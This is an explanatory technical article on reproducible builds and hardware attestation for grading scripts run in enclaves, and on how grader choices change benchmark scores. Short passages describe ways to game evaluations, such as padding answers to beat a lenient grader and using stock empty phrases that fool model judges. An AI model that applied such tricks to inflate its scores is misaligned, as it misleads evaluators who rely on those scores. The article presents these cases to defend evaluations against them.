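# Reproducible builds and code-hash attestation for grading scripts run in enclaves

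## What does it mean to attest a grader, and who needs it?

A grader is a program that compares a model's output with a reference answer and returns a verdict, usually correct or incorrect. Attesting a grader means having the computer's hardware sign a statement of which grading program ran, so that people who did not operate the computer can check the program's identity. Two organisations need this when they want a score both will accept, but neither will show the other its data. The signed statement identifies the program by its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A matching hash does not show that the program grades correctly, that it received the right inputs, or that it would return the same verdict on another machine.

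Suppose a model owner holds 500 outputs from an unreleased model, and an outside evaluator holds the 500 reference answers. The owner keeps the outputs secret because they reveal what the model can do. The evaluator keeps the answers secret because the test loses its value once anyone can train on them. Both send encrypted files to an enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot look into. A small program inside compares the two files line by line and releases only a score, such as 257 out of 500. Neither party can redo the grading, since each has only half of the data, so both rely on the program to grade correctly. Even small changes to the program can change the score substantially.

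UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes two ready-made graders in Inspect, the testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). `includes` looks for the right answer anywhere in the output and by default ignores capitalization, while `exact` requires the whole output to match the answer. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "The answer is C" and the right answer is A, `includes` marks it correct because the word "answer" contains an "a". If the right answer is C, `exact` marks the same output wrong because it is a sentence and not a single letter. Both graders have proper uses, but an owner who could slip in `includes`, or an evaluator who could slip in `exact`, would change the score with a one-word edit.

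Less obvious choices by a grader's author, such as how to treat responses the software cannot parse, can also change the score. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed Llama model inside an enclave on 500 prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They measured an accuracy of 51.4% with the unparseable responses included and 57.4% without them.

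All of these graders are deterministic, meaning they follow fixed rules and return the same verdict for the same input and settings. The standard example is an exact match on a multiple-choice letter. The alternative is a model judge, a language model used as the grader. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), an exam benchmark, gave GPT-5 the reference answer and a model's answer and asked only for "Correct" or "Incorrect". The stated reason was that string matching cannot reconcile "35" with "the answer is 35", though a rule that checks the end of the output would handle that case. It is harder to write rules that match "FBI" with "Federal Bureau of Investigation", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), and people use model judges for cases like this.

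### Who gains from a different grader

The owner's motive is the easier one to document. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading lab tried 27 private variants of a model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and then published the best scorer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that an owner can also give testers one version of a model and customers another. Neither trick changes the grader, but a lenient grader would serve the same purpose with less effort, since nobody would have to alter the model. On a test of dangerous abilities, the owner gains instead from a strict grader, which makes the model look harmless.

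An evaluator's motive for wanting a strict grader is more speculative. It might prefer a low score if it has publicly warned about the model, or if its benchmark loses prestige once models pass it. It has a clearer motive to obtain the data. The grader has to handle all 500 outputs in readable form, so an altered version could send them to the evaluator along with the score. An owner could likewise use an altered grader to obtain the answer key. Encryption doesn't prevent either leak. *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024), a guide to Intel's SGX enclaves by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that the hardware protects the enclave's memory from outside access but doesn't stop the code inside from disclosing data.

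This situation fits Bucknall and colleagues' definition of a mutual privacy problem, in which each party requires something that the other wants to hide. Let P_M be the information the model owner keeps private and R_M the information it requires from the evaluator, and let P_E and R_E be the same for the evaluator. The problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. In the example, each party would need the other's file to check the score.

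Attestation is mostly unnecessary if either the model's weights or the answer key can be made public. If the weights are public, the evaluator can download them and run the whole test itself. If the evaluator is willing to publish the answer key afterwards, the owner can regrade the outputs. The parties could also give both files to a neutral intermediary, but Bucknall and colleagues consider this politically difficult because owners would have to give up some control and everyone would have to trust the intermediary. Attestation is for cases where none of these options works. It also serves people outside the test, such as regulators and customers, who see only the published score. Schnabl and colleagues designed their enclave to publish its signed results to a public log for these people.

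### What the hardware signs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, that depends on the file's entire contents. Changing one character of the grader changes its hash. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists the properties that make this useful, including collision resistance, which means nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. This matters most when the suspect party wrote the grader. Without collision resistance, that party could prepare a fair grader and a lenient one with the same hash, show the evaluator the fair one and run the lenient one. Hash functions are also one-way, so a party can publish the hash of a secret file without revealing the file, provided the file is too long to guess.

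An enclave is a process or virtual machine whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates from the machine's operator. Intel SGX protects a single process, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip creates a new memory key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, among others. The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the scheme to work, from the processor's firmware up to the grader.

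Isolation alone would not help the two parties, because an enclave can contain any program. They also need a way to learn which program is inside, and some hardware does not provide one. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) surveys the main products and finds that Arm's widely used TrustZone-A isolates code but has no built-in attestation.

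Attestation begins with a measurement, which is a hash of the code loaded into the enclave, computed by the hardware or early boot software. The measurement covers the enclave's starting state, so anything that arrives later, such as the answer key, needs its own hash. Software inside the enclave can then request an attestation report, which contains the measurement and a small field of data that the software chooses. The hardware signs both with a key that traces back to secrets inside the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, so anyone can confirm that a report came from a genuine chip.

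To use a report, a party must compare it with a reference value, which is the measurement the party expects to see. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of attestation, notes that other documents call reference values "known-good values" or "golden measurements". It calls the party that makes the comparison the "verifier", a word that many machine learning papers use for the grader itself. The term "known-good" can mislead, because if the evaluator copies the reference value from the owner's website, a match shows only that the owner ran the program it had announced.

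*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains what a party can infer from an attestation report. The paper covers guardrails, programs that screen an AI agent's responses, but the same logic applies to graders. A public program f takes a public input x and a secret input s and produces a result r = f(x, s). The hardware records the measurement m of f. The program computes d = Hash(x, r), which goes into the report's free field. Anyone who has x, r and the source code of f can check the signature, compare m with the reference value and recompute d. If all three checks pass, f ran on x and produced r.

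They also tested whether the checks would detect tampering. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 trials. When they altered a random byte of the report, the signature check failed in all 100 trials, and when they altered the response, the recomputed hash revealed the change in all 100. These trials confirm that the checks work as designed on one Amazon service, but they did not include attacks on the hardware.

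The value d leaves out the secret input s, which suits a developer who wants to hide an agent. In the grading example, however, both files are secret, so a report that left them out would tie the score to the grader but not to any particular outputs or answers. Grading therefore also needs a run record, which lists hashes of the grader, its settings, the answer key, the outputs and the verdicts. The signature on the report then covers this record.

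A hash of a secret file is of little use to someone who has nothing to compare it with. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) addresses the same problem for private inputs by assuming that the input's owner publishes a commitment, a value that others can check against the hash in the report. If the evaluator commits to its answer key before the test, it cannot quietly switch keys afterwards. However, an evaluator can still commit to a key with wrong answers, and an owner can commit to outputs that a different model or a person wrote.

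The attestation report also doesn't guarantee that a second run would give the same result as the first. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three similar processor set-ups and got accuracies of 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attributed the differences to random sampling of words. This variation came from the model under test, not the grader, but a model judge that samples its words in the same way could vary too.

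Trask and colleagues have each party check the report and release its data only if every measurement matches. A party that checks after releasing its data can still reject a score from the wrong grader, but it cannot get back any data that grader copied out.

### From a signed hash to a program someone has read

A measurement is a string of characters, and nobody can tell from it whether the grader is fair. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, describe the argument that leads from the string to a judgement about the program. It needs all three of these links: the attestation report ties the run to a binary (the compiled file that the machine executes), a reproducible build ties the binary to source code, and reading the source code ties it to the behaviour that the parties intended.

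Without an attestation report, two parties can agree on the source code, read it all and build it to the same hash, but the machine's operator can still run a different program and return an invented score. A careless check of the report offers little more protection. On Intel's enclaves, a report can also identify the developer who signed the program. A party that checks the developer's identity but not the measurement will accept any program that developer signs, including a lenient grader.

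The build link is the one most often missing in practice. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. Identical behaviour is not enough, because a single differing bit changes the hash. Without a reproducible build, the parties learn that the enclave ran some fixed program but not which one. Trail of Bits see only two alternatives: trust someone who vouches for the enclave, or audit the compiled binary. If the owner is the one vouching, an evaluator who suspects the owner still has to rely on the trust that attestation was supposed to replace.

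Wilde and colleagues examined 115 enclave deployments from a public list of SGX projects and two cloud marketplaces. They reproduced the measurements of ten, three of them only with unpublished information from the developers. They could not begin on 88 of the 115 because the source code, a reference measurement, or both were not public. A small grader that two parties write for the purpose should be easier to rebuild than most of those products, but if it runs in a virtual-machine enclave, rebuilding it also means rebuilding the operating system beneath it. Even the 2026 double-blind evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite depended on system software that outsiders could not rebuild.

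A reproducible build also adds no security until someone rebuilds the code and compares the result. *Attestable builds* (2025) attributes the security benefit to independent builders who keep checking that the distributed files match their own. Two parties who distrust each other have good reason to check for themselves. A customer who reads the score a year later depends on someone having checked, though one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

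The parties still need to read the grader's code. If the attestation report is genuine and both have built the grader to the same hash, they know exactly which program produced the score. But if neither has looked closely at the code, the program may still be lenient or copy files out. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one of the guardrails caught only 54% of unsafe content, even though a valid proof could show that it had run. They warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

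Open source code also has a drawback, because the party under test can read it. Volkswagen's engineers knew the US emissions test well enough to write software that recognised it from steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. Bucknall and colleagues use this case to argue for keeping some test methods private. Cheating a grader can be much simpler. If the agreed program is `includes` and every answer is a letter from A to D, an owner who has read the source can submit "A B C D" 500 times and score 500 out of 500 with a matching hash.

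## How much can the choice of grader change a score?

An owner and an evaluator can easily see how the `includes` and `exact` graders differ. Graders for mathematics involve more choices, and less visible ones, because a correct answer can take many forms. One half may appear as 1/2, 0.5, or `\frac{1}{2}` in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas. A rule-based grader, the usual kind of deterministic grader for such answers, handles these forms in four steps, each with a setting that can change the verdict. It extracts the final answer from the output, normalizes the text, compares the two answers as numbers and, if they still differ, compares them as algebraic expressions.

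### Four steps and their settings

A model's output may be a page of reasoning, so the grader first has to find the answer in it. Many graders look for `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that models learn to put around a final answer. Others look for a phrase such as "The answer is" or take the last number in the output. If an output ends with "`\boxed{12}`, which is 3 more than 9", a grader that looks for the box finds 12 and a grader that takes the last number finds 9. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on grader errors, reports that the rule for extracting the answer can by itself shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

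Next the grader normalizes the text by deleting or rewriting whatever its author considered inessential, such as spaces, dollar signs, a final full stop or a unit. In the maths grader that Ant Group (2025) published with its training software, the list of units includes "degree", "mph", "ft", "mile" and "monkey". Deleting such words lets "12 monkey" match 12, but a grader that deletes both "ft" and "mile" treats five feet and five miles as the same answer. Commas can also cause errors. Hugging Face's popular grading library, Math-Verify, relies on a LaTeX parser whose documentation, *latex2sympy2-extended 1.11.0*, warns that the parser can read 1,233 as a number on its own but not inside an expression such as 1,233x.

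The third step compares numbers, usually with a tolerance so that 3.1416 can match π. With a relative tolerance τ, the grader accepts an answer a against a reference g if |a − g| ≤ τ|g|. If τ is 0.0001, a reference of 1,000 allows an error of 0.1, so the grader rejects 1,001. A reference of 10,000 allows an error of 1, so the grader accepts 10,001. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a grader with this tolerance on 1,287 answers that were off by one. The grader rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. The average error rate of 16% doesn't show this pattern. The tolerance suits physical measurements, but if the question asks for a count and the reference is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong.

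If the numbers don't match, or the answers contain variables, the grader parses both answers into expressions and uses a library such as SymPy to check algebraically whether they are equal. The result depends on the parser, the order in which the program passes the two answers, and the time limit for the check. Math-Verify works with three versions of ANTLR, the software that runs its parser. A copy of the Math-Verify documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, advises users always to specify which version. Even a good parser misses some matches. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports that SymPy did not recognise −4ni and −4in as equal when the reference answer set the imaginary unit i in upright type.

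Some rejections are debatable. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a grader that rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. They count this as an error, but a teacher who had asked for lowest terms would also reject 12/36.

### The same library, two different graders

Xin's audit is the most detailed measurement of how much such settings matter. Xin, an independent researcher, applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic and the rest came from three public maths datasets. The synthetic answers cover forms that are rare in the datasets, such as sets and intervals. Some transformations preserve the meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing `\dfrac` for `\frac`, so any rejection is a grader error and nobody needs to adjudicate. Others change the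 meaning, such as adding 1, so any acceptance is an error. A third group, which includes adding units, has no agreed right verdict, and Xin reported it separately. Xin ran four graders on the transformed answers, which produced 307,420 verdicts in total.

| Grader | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got any verdict | Accepted, synthetic references excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 87.8% |
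| Cascade of string, number and SymPy checks | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | 57.5% |

The bottom two rows are the same version of the same library with two different settings, which a user can switch between with one argument. According to the documentation, the choice depends on how the answers are written. Xin found that the two settings disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 equivalent pairs. Every pair should have been graded "correct", so one of the settings was wrong in each disagreement.

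Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the errors under the LaTeX setting and 74.1% under the plain one, while hard algebra caused few. Both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction with a full stop after it. The cascade never rejected an equivalent rewrite that it could parse, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent rewrites. It also accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000.

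The acceptance rates in the table cover different sets of rewrites, because Xin scored each grader only on the kinds it is supposed to handle. That left 22,953 rewrites for the plain setting and 31,266 for the LaTeX setting. Xin's category figures imply that the plain setting would accept only about 42% of the full 31,266. More importantly, the rewrites were constructed, not taken from real model outputs. A model may end every answer with a full stop or never do so, and Xin did not estimate how often each form occurs in practice, so the 41-point range between the graders is not a difference in benchmark scores.

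For real outputs, the closest evidence comes from Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. They ran three rule-based graders on 750 responses from three models, two Llamas and a Qwen, to 250 maths problems known to be hard to grade or hard to solve. A simple checker from verl, a package for training models, accepted 10.1% of the correct responses. The other two graders both used Math-Verify, which accepted 68.4% when called through verl's wrapper and 38.6% when called directly.

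Tao and colleagues report these as error rates, but their figures imply that about 51% of the responses were correct. The simple checker would have given a score of about 5%, Math-Verify called directly about 21%, and Math-Verify called through the wrapper about 35%. The two ways of using Math-Verify therefore differ by 14 points on identical outputs, though the gaps between graders should be smaller on ordinary problems.

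*Math-Verify*'s own documentation lists a score of 8.0% under a grader called Harness, 12.9% under Qwen's grader and 13.3% under Math-Verify. It presents the highest score as a sign of accuracy, but a higher score can't establish that by itself, since a lenient grader would also produce one. For a model owner with 500 outputs, the choice of grader would change the number of answers marked correct from 40 to 66.

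The statement "graded with Math-Verify" is therefore too vague for two parties to hold each other to. They need to specify the version, the settings (including the extraction rule and any tolerance), and the runtime. The version matters because releases change verdicts. One release fixed a bug that had kept the library from reading numbers such as 0,125 as decimals. The runtime matters too, since Xin notes that the grader behaves differently under different versions of ANTLR. Xin's audit used Math-Verify 0.9.0 with ANTLR 4.13.2, which is the level of detail required. An attested hash can pin all of these details, but only if it covers the settings and the ANTLR parser as well as the grading script.

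### Rules compared with model judges

Fixing a grader's code in place doesn't make the grader accurate. One objection to rule-based graders is that they can reject correct answers that a language model would have understood. The two kinds of grader can be compared on precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. A strict grader tends to have high precision and low recall.

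*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the precision and recall of three rule-based graders: verl's simple checker, Qwen's grader and Math-Verify. The graders marked answers from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on four maths datasets. GPT-4o's verdicts served as the ground truth, and two people who checked 1,000 of them almost always agreed. All three graders had a precision of at least 0.99 on every dataset, so almost all the answers they accepted were correct. Their average recall ranged from 0.86 for verl's checker to 0.93 for Math-Verify, which means they missed between 7% and 14% of correct answers. One of the missed answers was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4.

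The same graders did much worse outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset of questions from physics, finance and other fields, recall (the share of correct answers that a grader accepts) fell to 0.35 for verl's checker, 0.47 for Math-Verify and 0.58 for Qwen's grader. Huang and colleagues also found that recall was lower for outputs from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. If that trend holds, scores from a fixed grader will understate progress more as models improve.

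*TinyV* (2025) examined outputs that a rule-based grader had rejected on a large maths dataset and found that the most common causes of wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation. Gupta and Joshi report that the study covered 226,000 rejected outputs, of which 38.5% were correct.

A model judge can handle many of these cases, but it makes errors of its own, often by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report results from Cai and colleagues, who tested a rule-based grader and a model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These figures cover only one judge, which Gupta and Joshi do not name, so they don't show how accurate model judges can be.

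The effect on a score depends on how good the tested model is. Let p be the true share of correct outputs, β the share of correct outputs that the grader rejects and α the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The reported score is then

s = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

If half of the 500 outputs are correct, the rule reports about 45% and the judge about 59%. If 67.5% are correct, the judge's two kinds of error cancel out and it reports the correct score, even though it misjudges about 22% of the outputs. An evaluator who checked only whether the total was plausible would miss these errors. The rule's errors can only lower the score, which hurts the model owner except on a test of dangerous abilities.

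### Where judges do better

The model judge in Cai and colleagues' comparison did poorly, but later results for model judges are much better. Aggarwal and colleagues wanted to grade answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions, which have many valid forms. They had two people label each of 200 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. In half, only Math-Verify accepted the answer, and in the other half only o3 did. The labellers agreed on 168 cases. On these, o3 matched the human verdict 94.0% of the time, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B 95.2%, the small Qwen3-4B 92.3% and Math-Verify 6.0%.

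Math-Verify's 6.0% covers only the cases where the two graders disagreed. When two graders disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, one of them must be right, so the 6.0% is what remains after o3's 94.0%. The result shows that o3 was right in nearly all of the disagreements, but not how often they occur, and it leaves out every case in which both graders made the same mistake.

The reported precision and recall also imply that Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 of the 168 answers and wrongly rejected 70. Aggarwal and colleagues deliberately balanced the sample, so the counts don't measure how often these errors usually occur, but they show that a rule-based grader can accept wrong answers when the answers are complex. The near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues measured may hold only for the shorter answers in their datasets.

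The case for model judges is strongest where answers are free-form. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 50,000 answers from many subjects that Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct. A rule-based grader built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% of them, while a small model judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 78.7%. The rule-based grader did worst on lists and short texts. It rejected 4.9 N·m where the reference was 4.9 J, although the two units are equal, and it rejected a full sentence that gave both of the requested pressures. Covering such cases would take many rules, and the next dataset would need different ones.

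The 78.7% overstates the judge's accuracy for two reasons. Ma and colleagues trained the judge on Gemini's own verdicts, so its agreement with Gemini partly measures how well it learned to copy them. The sample also contained only answers that Gemini had accepted, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 100%. In later tests by other researchers, the judge's average recall was 0.97 on Huang and colleagues' maths outputs but 0.50 on Tao and colleagues' hard-to-grade problems. On those problems, Math-Verify with verl's wrapper had higher recall and accepted no wrong answers, while the judge accepted 6.3% of them. A judge's accuracy figure, like a rule-based grader's, therefore applies to a particular set of questions.

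A judge also has settings that can change the score. Tao and colleagues tested AceMath-7B-RM, a model that gives each answer a numerical score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose a pass mark, and two parties with opposite interests would have reason to disagree about it. With a pass mark of 1, the model accepted 91.7% of correct answers and 46.4% of wrong ones. With a pass mark of 7, those rates fell to 62.4% and 18.1%.

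Judges are also easier to fool, by accident or on purpose. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted, on average, 80.6% of outputs that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase with no answer after it. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Results vary with the trick, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of these empty answers, but no type of trick in the main tests by Huang and colleagues fooled it more than 1.3% of the time. The model owner supplies the outputs, so the evaluator has reason to worry about such tricks even if the judge grades honest outputs accurately.

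All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably grade better. For free-form answers, a strong judge is already far more accurate than a rule-based grader. For short mathematical answers, the advantage is small. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B as a judge and Math-Verify both had an average recall of about 0.93. If the parties used a judge for these answers, they would give up a grader that returns the same verdict every time and gain little accuracy.

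### Writing questions that a rule can grade

Much of the accuracy gap comes from the questions, which the evaluator writes. Aggarwal and colleagues give some indirect evidence of how much the choice of questions can help. They trained a small model, using different graders to determine which of its answers to reward. Replacing Math-Verify with GPT-OSS-120B raised the model's average test score from 28.7 to 30.5 when the training questions had mostly numerical or other simple answers, and from 16.3 to 31.8 when the answers were complex mathematical objects.

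The simplest way to make grading more reliable is to fix the answer format, for instance as one letter from A to D on the last line. The grader then doesn't have to compare algebraic expressions or apply a numerical tolerance. But the format must be enforced, since Ma and colleagues found that rule-based graders fail even on multiple-choice questions when a model writes out the text of an option instead of its letter. Multiple choice also changes what the test measures and makes it easier, because a model can work backwards from the options. On a set of graduate-level questions in mathematics and engineering, Aggarwal and colleagues found that o3 scored 69.1% with the options and 57.2% without them, while Qwen3-235B scored 69.3% with them and 53.7% without.

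Integer answers keep more of it. The grader can compare them exactly, so the problem with 10,001 disappears. Competition setters often convert other answers into integers, for example by asking for m + n when the answer is a fraction m/n in lowest terms. This loses a little information, because 2/5 and 3/4 both give 7, but a wrong answer will seldom give the right sum. Physics questions can name the unit and ask only for the number, which removes the dispute between joules and newton-metres.

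Where integers are too restrictive, the parties can agree on a grammar, an exact rule for which strings count as answers. It might allow an optional minus sign, then digits, then optionally a slash and more digits, and nothing else. The owner can check all 500 outputs against this rule before submitting them, without seeing the answer key, and the evaluator can check the key without seeing the outputs. This lets them find formatting errors while they can still be corrected. The parties can also use Xin's method at this stage, rewriting some answers that aren't secret in ways that preserve or change the meaning, to see whether the grader gives the verdicts they both expect. If the grader rejects an answer because of a trailing full stop, they can fix that before they agree on a hash.

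Some questions will still be hard to grade after all of this, and a combined grader is an option for those. Huang and colleagues ran Math-Verify first and passed only the answers it rejected to a judge. With the judge from Ma and colleagues, average recall rose from 0.93 to 0.99 and precision stayed at 0.98 or above. In a dispute between two parties, it would make sense to publish the two counts separately, for example 230 answers accepted by the rule-based grader and 27 more by the judge, so that a reader who distrusts the judge can use the first number.

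Finally, the grader should be able to return "no verdict" when it can't parse an answer, crashes or runs out of time. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* already returns the status "ERROR" instead of "incorrect" when the reference answer is missing. Xin argues for reporting failures separately because a grader that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have rejected them all. Schnabl and colleagues measured accuracies of 51.4% and 57.4% for one Llama model, which are consistent with 257 correct answers, 191 incorrect ones and 52 that the software could not parse. With all three counts, readers can compute the accuracy with or without the unparsed answers.

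The parties still have to agree beforehand which percentage is the official score. If the total excludes answers without a verdict, a model owner can raise the score by submitting gibberish wherever the model is unsure. If those answers count as wrong, an evaluator gains from a grader that fails to parse unusual but correct answers.

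## How can two parties build the same grader to the same hash?

Once the owner and the evaluator have agreed on a grader's code, settings and library versions, each must build it on its own machine and get the same hash. They can then use that hash as a reference value without having to trust each other's result. With ordinary tools, the two hashes usually differ, even when both parties are honest and start from identical source code.

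Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, measured how often repeated builds produce different hashes with Docker, a common tool for packaging a program and the system files it needs into an image. A Dockerfile lists the steps for building the image. Solarin took 2,000 public projects with Dockerfiles, found 1,123 that still built, and built each of those twice on the same platform. Only 30 (2.7%) produced the same hash both times. Fixing the timestamps made the hashes match for another 209, and the remaining 884 still differed.

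### Why identical source gives different files

Many tools write the current time into their output. A C compiler does so wherever the source code contains the macro `__DATE__`, and archive programs record when each file last changed. The standard remedy is `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) that holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* lists the tools that use this date instead of the clock, including GCC, Clang and Docker's build tool. Resetting the clock before each build would not be enough, because the last steps of a long build run at a slightly different moment every time. If a tool cannot be given a fixed date, someone has to correct its output afterwards. Microsoft's assembler always writes the time into its files, for example, so the developers of the Chromium browser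 wrote a script to correct them (LLVM Project, 2019).

Compilers also record the source code's directory so that a debugger can find the code later. If the owner builds in `/home/owner/grader` and the evaluator in `/srv/build`, the two programs contain different paths. Reproducible Builds' *Build path* describes a compiler option, `-ffile-prefix-map`, that replaces the start of each path with a fixed string. However, some packages copy their compiler options, including the original path, into the finished program. It is simpler for both parties to build at the same path.

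A build often ends by packing files into an archive. By default, most archive formats store the files in whatever order the disk returns them, along with each file's date, owner and permissions. Reproducible Builds' *Archive metadata* gives an option in the archive program `tar` to keep each of these the same across builds. It also warns that alphabetical order depends on the computer's language settings, and that Git's own archive command does not guarantee the same output every time.

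When GCC optimizes a whole program at the linking stage, it writes random identifiers into its output files. Reproducible Builds' *Randomness* suggests setting `-frandom-seed` to the file's name so that the identifiers are the same each time. Clang needs no such option, according to its developer, the LLVM Project.

Builds also leave logs and caches behind. Among the images that still differed after Solarin fixed the timestamps, 43% had different system logs and 37% had different caches. Deleting these files in the same step that creates them fixes this.

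Unpinned dependencies are the most serious cause, because they can change the grader's verdicts as well as its hash. The command `pip install sympy` fetches whichever version of SymPy is newest that day. Naming an exact version helps, but that package's own dependencies can still change. Solarin's example of a repaired Dockerfile has this flaw. It pins Flask, a Python web library, to version 3.0.0, and two builds in a row match. But Flask needs several other packages whose versions the file doesn't fix, so a build next year could differ. Pinning has to cover every package, and it should use hashes, because a version number doesn't guarantee that the package's contents are the same.

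### Building a small maths grader

Suppose the grader is a short program, `grade.py`, that uses the parser latex2sympy2-extended to turn a model's output and a reference answer into expressions, then uses SymPy to compare them. It needs four packages: SymPy, the parser, the ANTLR software that runs the parser, and mpmath, an arithmetic library that SymPy requires.

The parties first list the packages they chose, each with an exact version, and run `pip-compile --generate-hashes` as MLflow's *Secure Installs* describes. This writes a `requirements.txt` file that lists every package, including mpmath, with the hashes of its files. pip's *Secure installs* explains that if any package in the file has a hash, pip, Python's package installer, won't install a package whose hash is missing or wrong. Since version 26.2, the flag `--no-require-hashes` relaxes this rule, so both parties should check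 that their build script doesn't contain it.

Next, they download the four packages and store copies with the source code and the base image described below. Without these copies, the grader could become impossible to rebuild if an author withdraws a package. Reproducible Builds' *Volatile inputs can disappear* gives the example of the FreeBSD operating system, whose developers mirror the source files of the software they package. The copies matter most for a regulator or customer who wants to repeat the build a year later.

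The build itself runs in a container, a running copy of an image that is isolated from the rest of the machine. This gives both parties the same directory names, Python interpreter and version of `tar`. The image they start from is called the base image. A label such as `python:3.12-slim` can point to a different image next month, so they add its digest, which is the image's hash:

```
docker run --rm --network none -v "$PWD":/work -w /work \
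  python:3.12-slim@sha256:<digest> sh build.sh
```

The option `--network none` cuts off the internet, so a forgotten dependency causes an error instead of a silent download. The script `build.sh` contains five commands:

```
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1767225600
pip install --no-index --find-links wheels --require-hashes \
  --only-binary :all: --no-compile --target app -r requirements.txt
cp grade.py app/
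tar --format=ustar --sort=name --mode=a=rX,u+w --owner=0 --group=0 \
  --numeric-owner --mtime="@$SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH" -cf grader.tar app
sha256sum grader.tar
```

The first line sets the date to 1 January 2026. Reproducible Builds suggests using the time of the last change in Git, but any date works if both parties use it. The second command installs the packages from the stored copies in the folder `wheels`. The option `--only-binary`, which *Use “pip install” safely* recommends, makes pip accept only ready-made packages, so it doesn't run their build scripts. The `tar` command sorts the files by name and gives them all the same date, owner and permissions. The last command prints the hash.

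The option `--no-compile` deals with a problem specific to Python. To start faster, Python saves a compiled copy of each source file with the ending `.pyc`. *PEP 552* (Peterson, 2017) explains that the start of a `.pyc` file traditionally contains the time its source file last changed, so that Python can tell whether the copy is out of date. The proposal, adopted in Python 3.7, allows a hash of the source file instead. According to Python's documentation for `py_compile`, setting `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` switches to the hash automatically.

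That removes the timestamp, but Peterson acknowledged that other problems can make `.pyc` files vary, and the Python developer vstinner (2020) cautioned that the change doesn't make their contents fully reproducible. Leaving the files out is safer for a small grader. Python then compiles the source each time the grader starts, which makes startup slightly slower. Any new `.pyc` files it writes inside the running enclave don't affect the measurement, which covers only the starting state.

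Pinning a package doesn't rule out malicious code in it, so the parties still have to read it. All four packages consist mainly of ordinary Python files, but ANTLR generates part of the LaTeX parser from a grammar. The generated code contains long lists of numbers that nobody can review by eye. To check it, the parties can run the same version of ANTLR on the grammar and compare the output with the code in the package.

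Both parties now run the build, preferably on machines that differ in user name, date, number of processor cores and file system. Two builds on one machine can match even if the output depends on these details, since the builds share them all. Both machines need the same processor type because the base image contains compiled programs. If one party lies about its result, the other is unaffected, since each relies only on the hash it computed itself.

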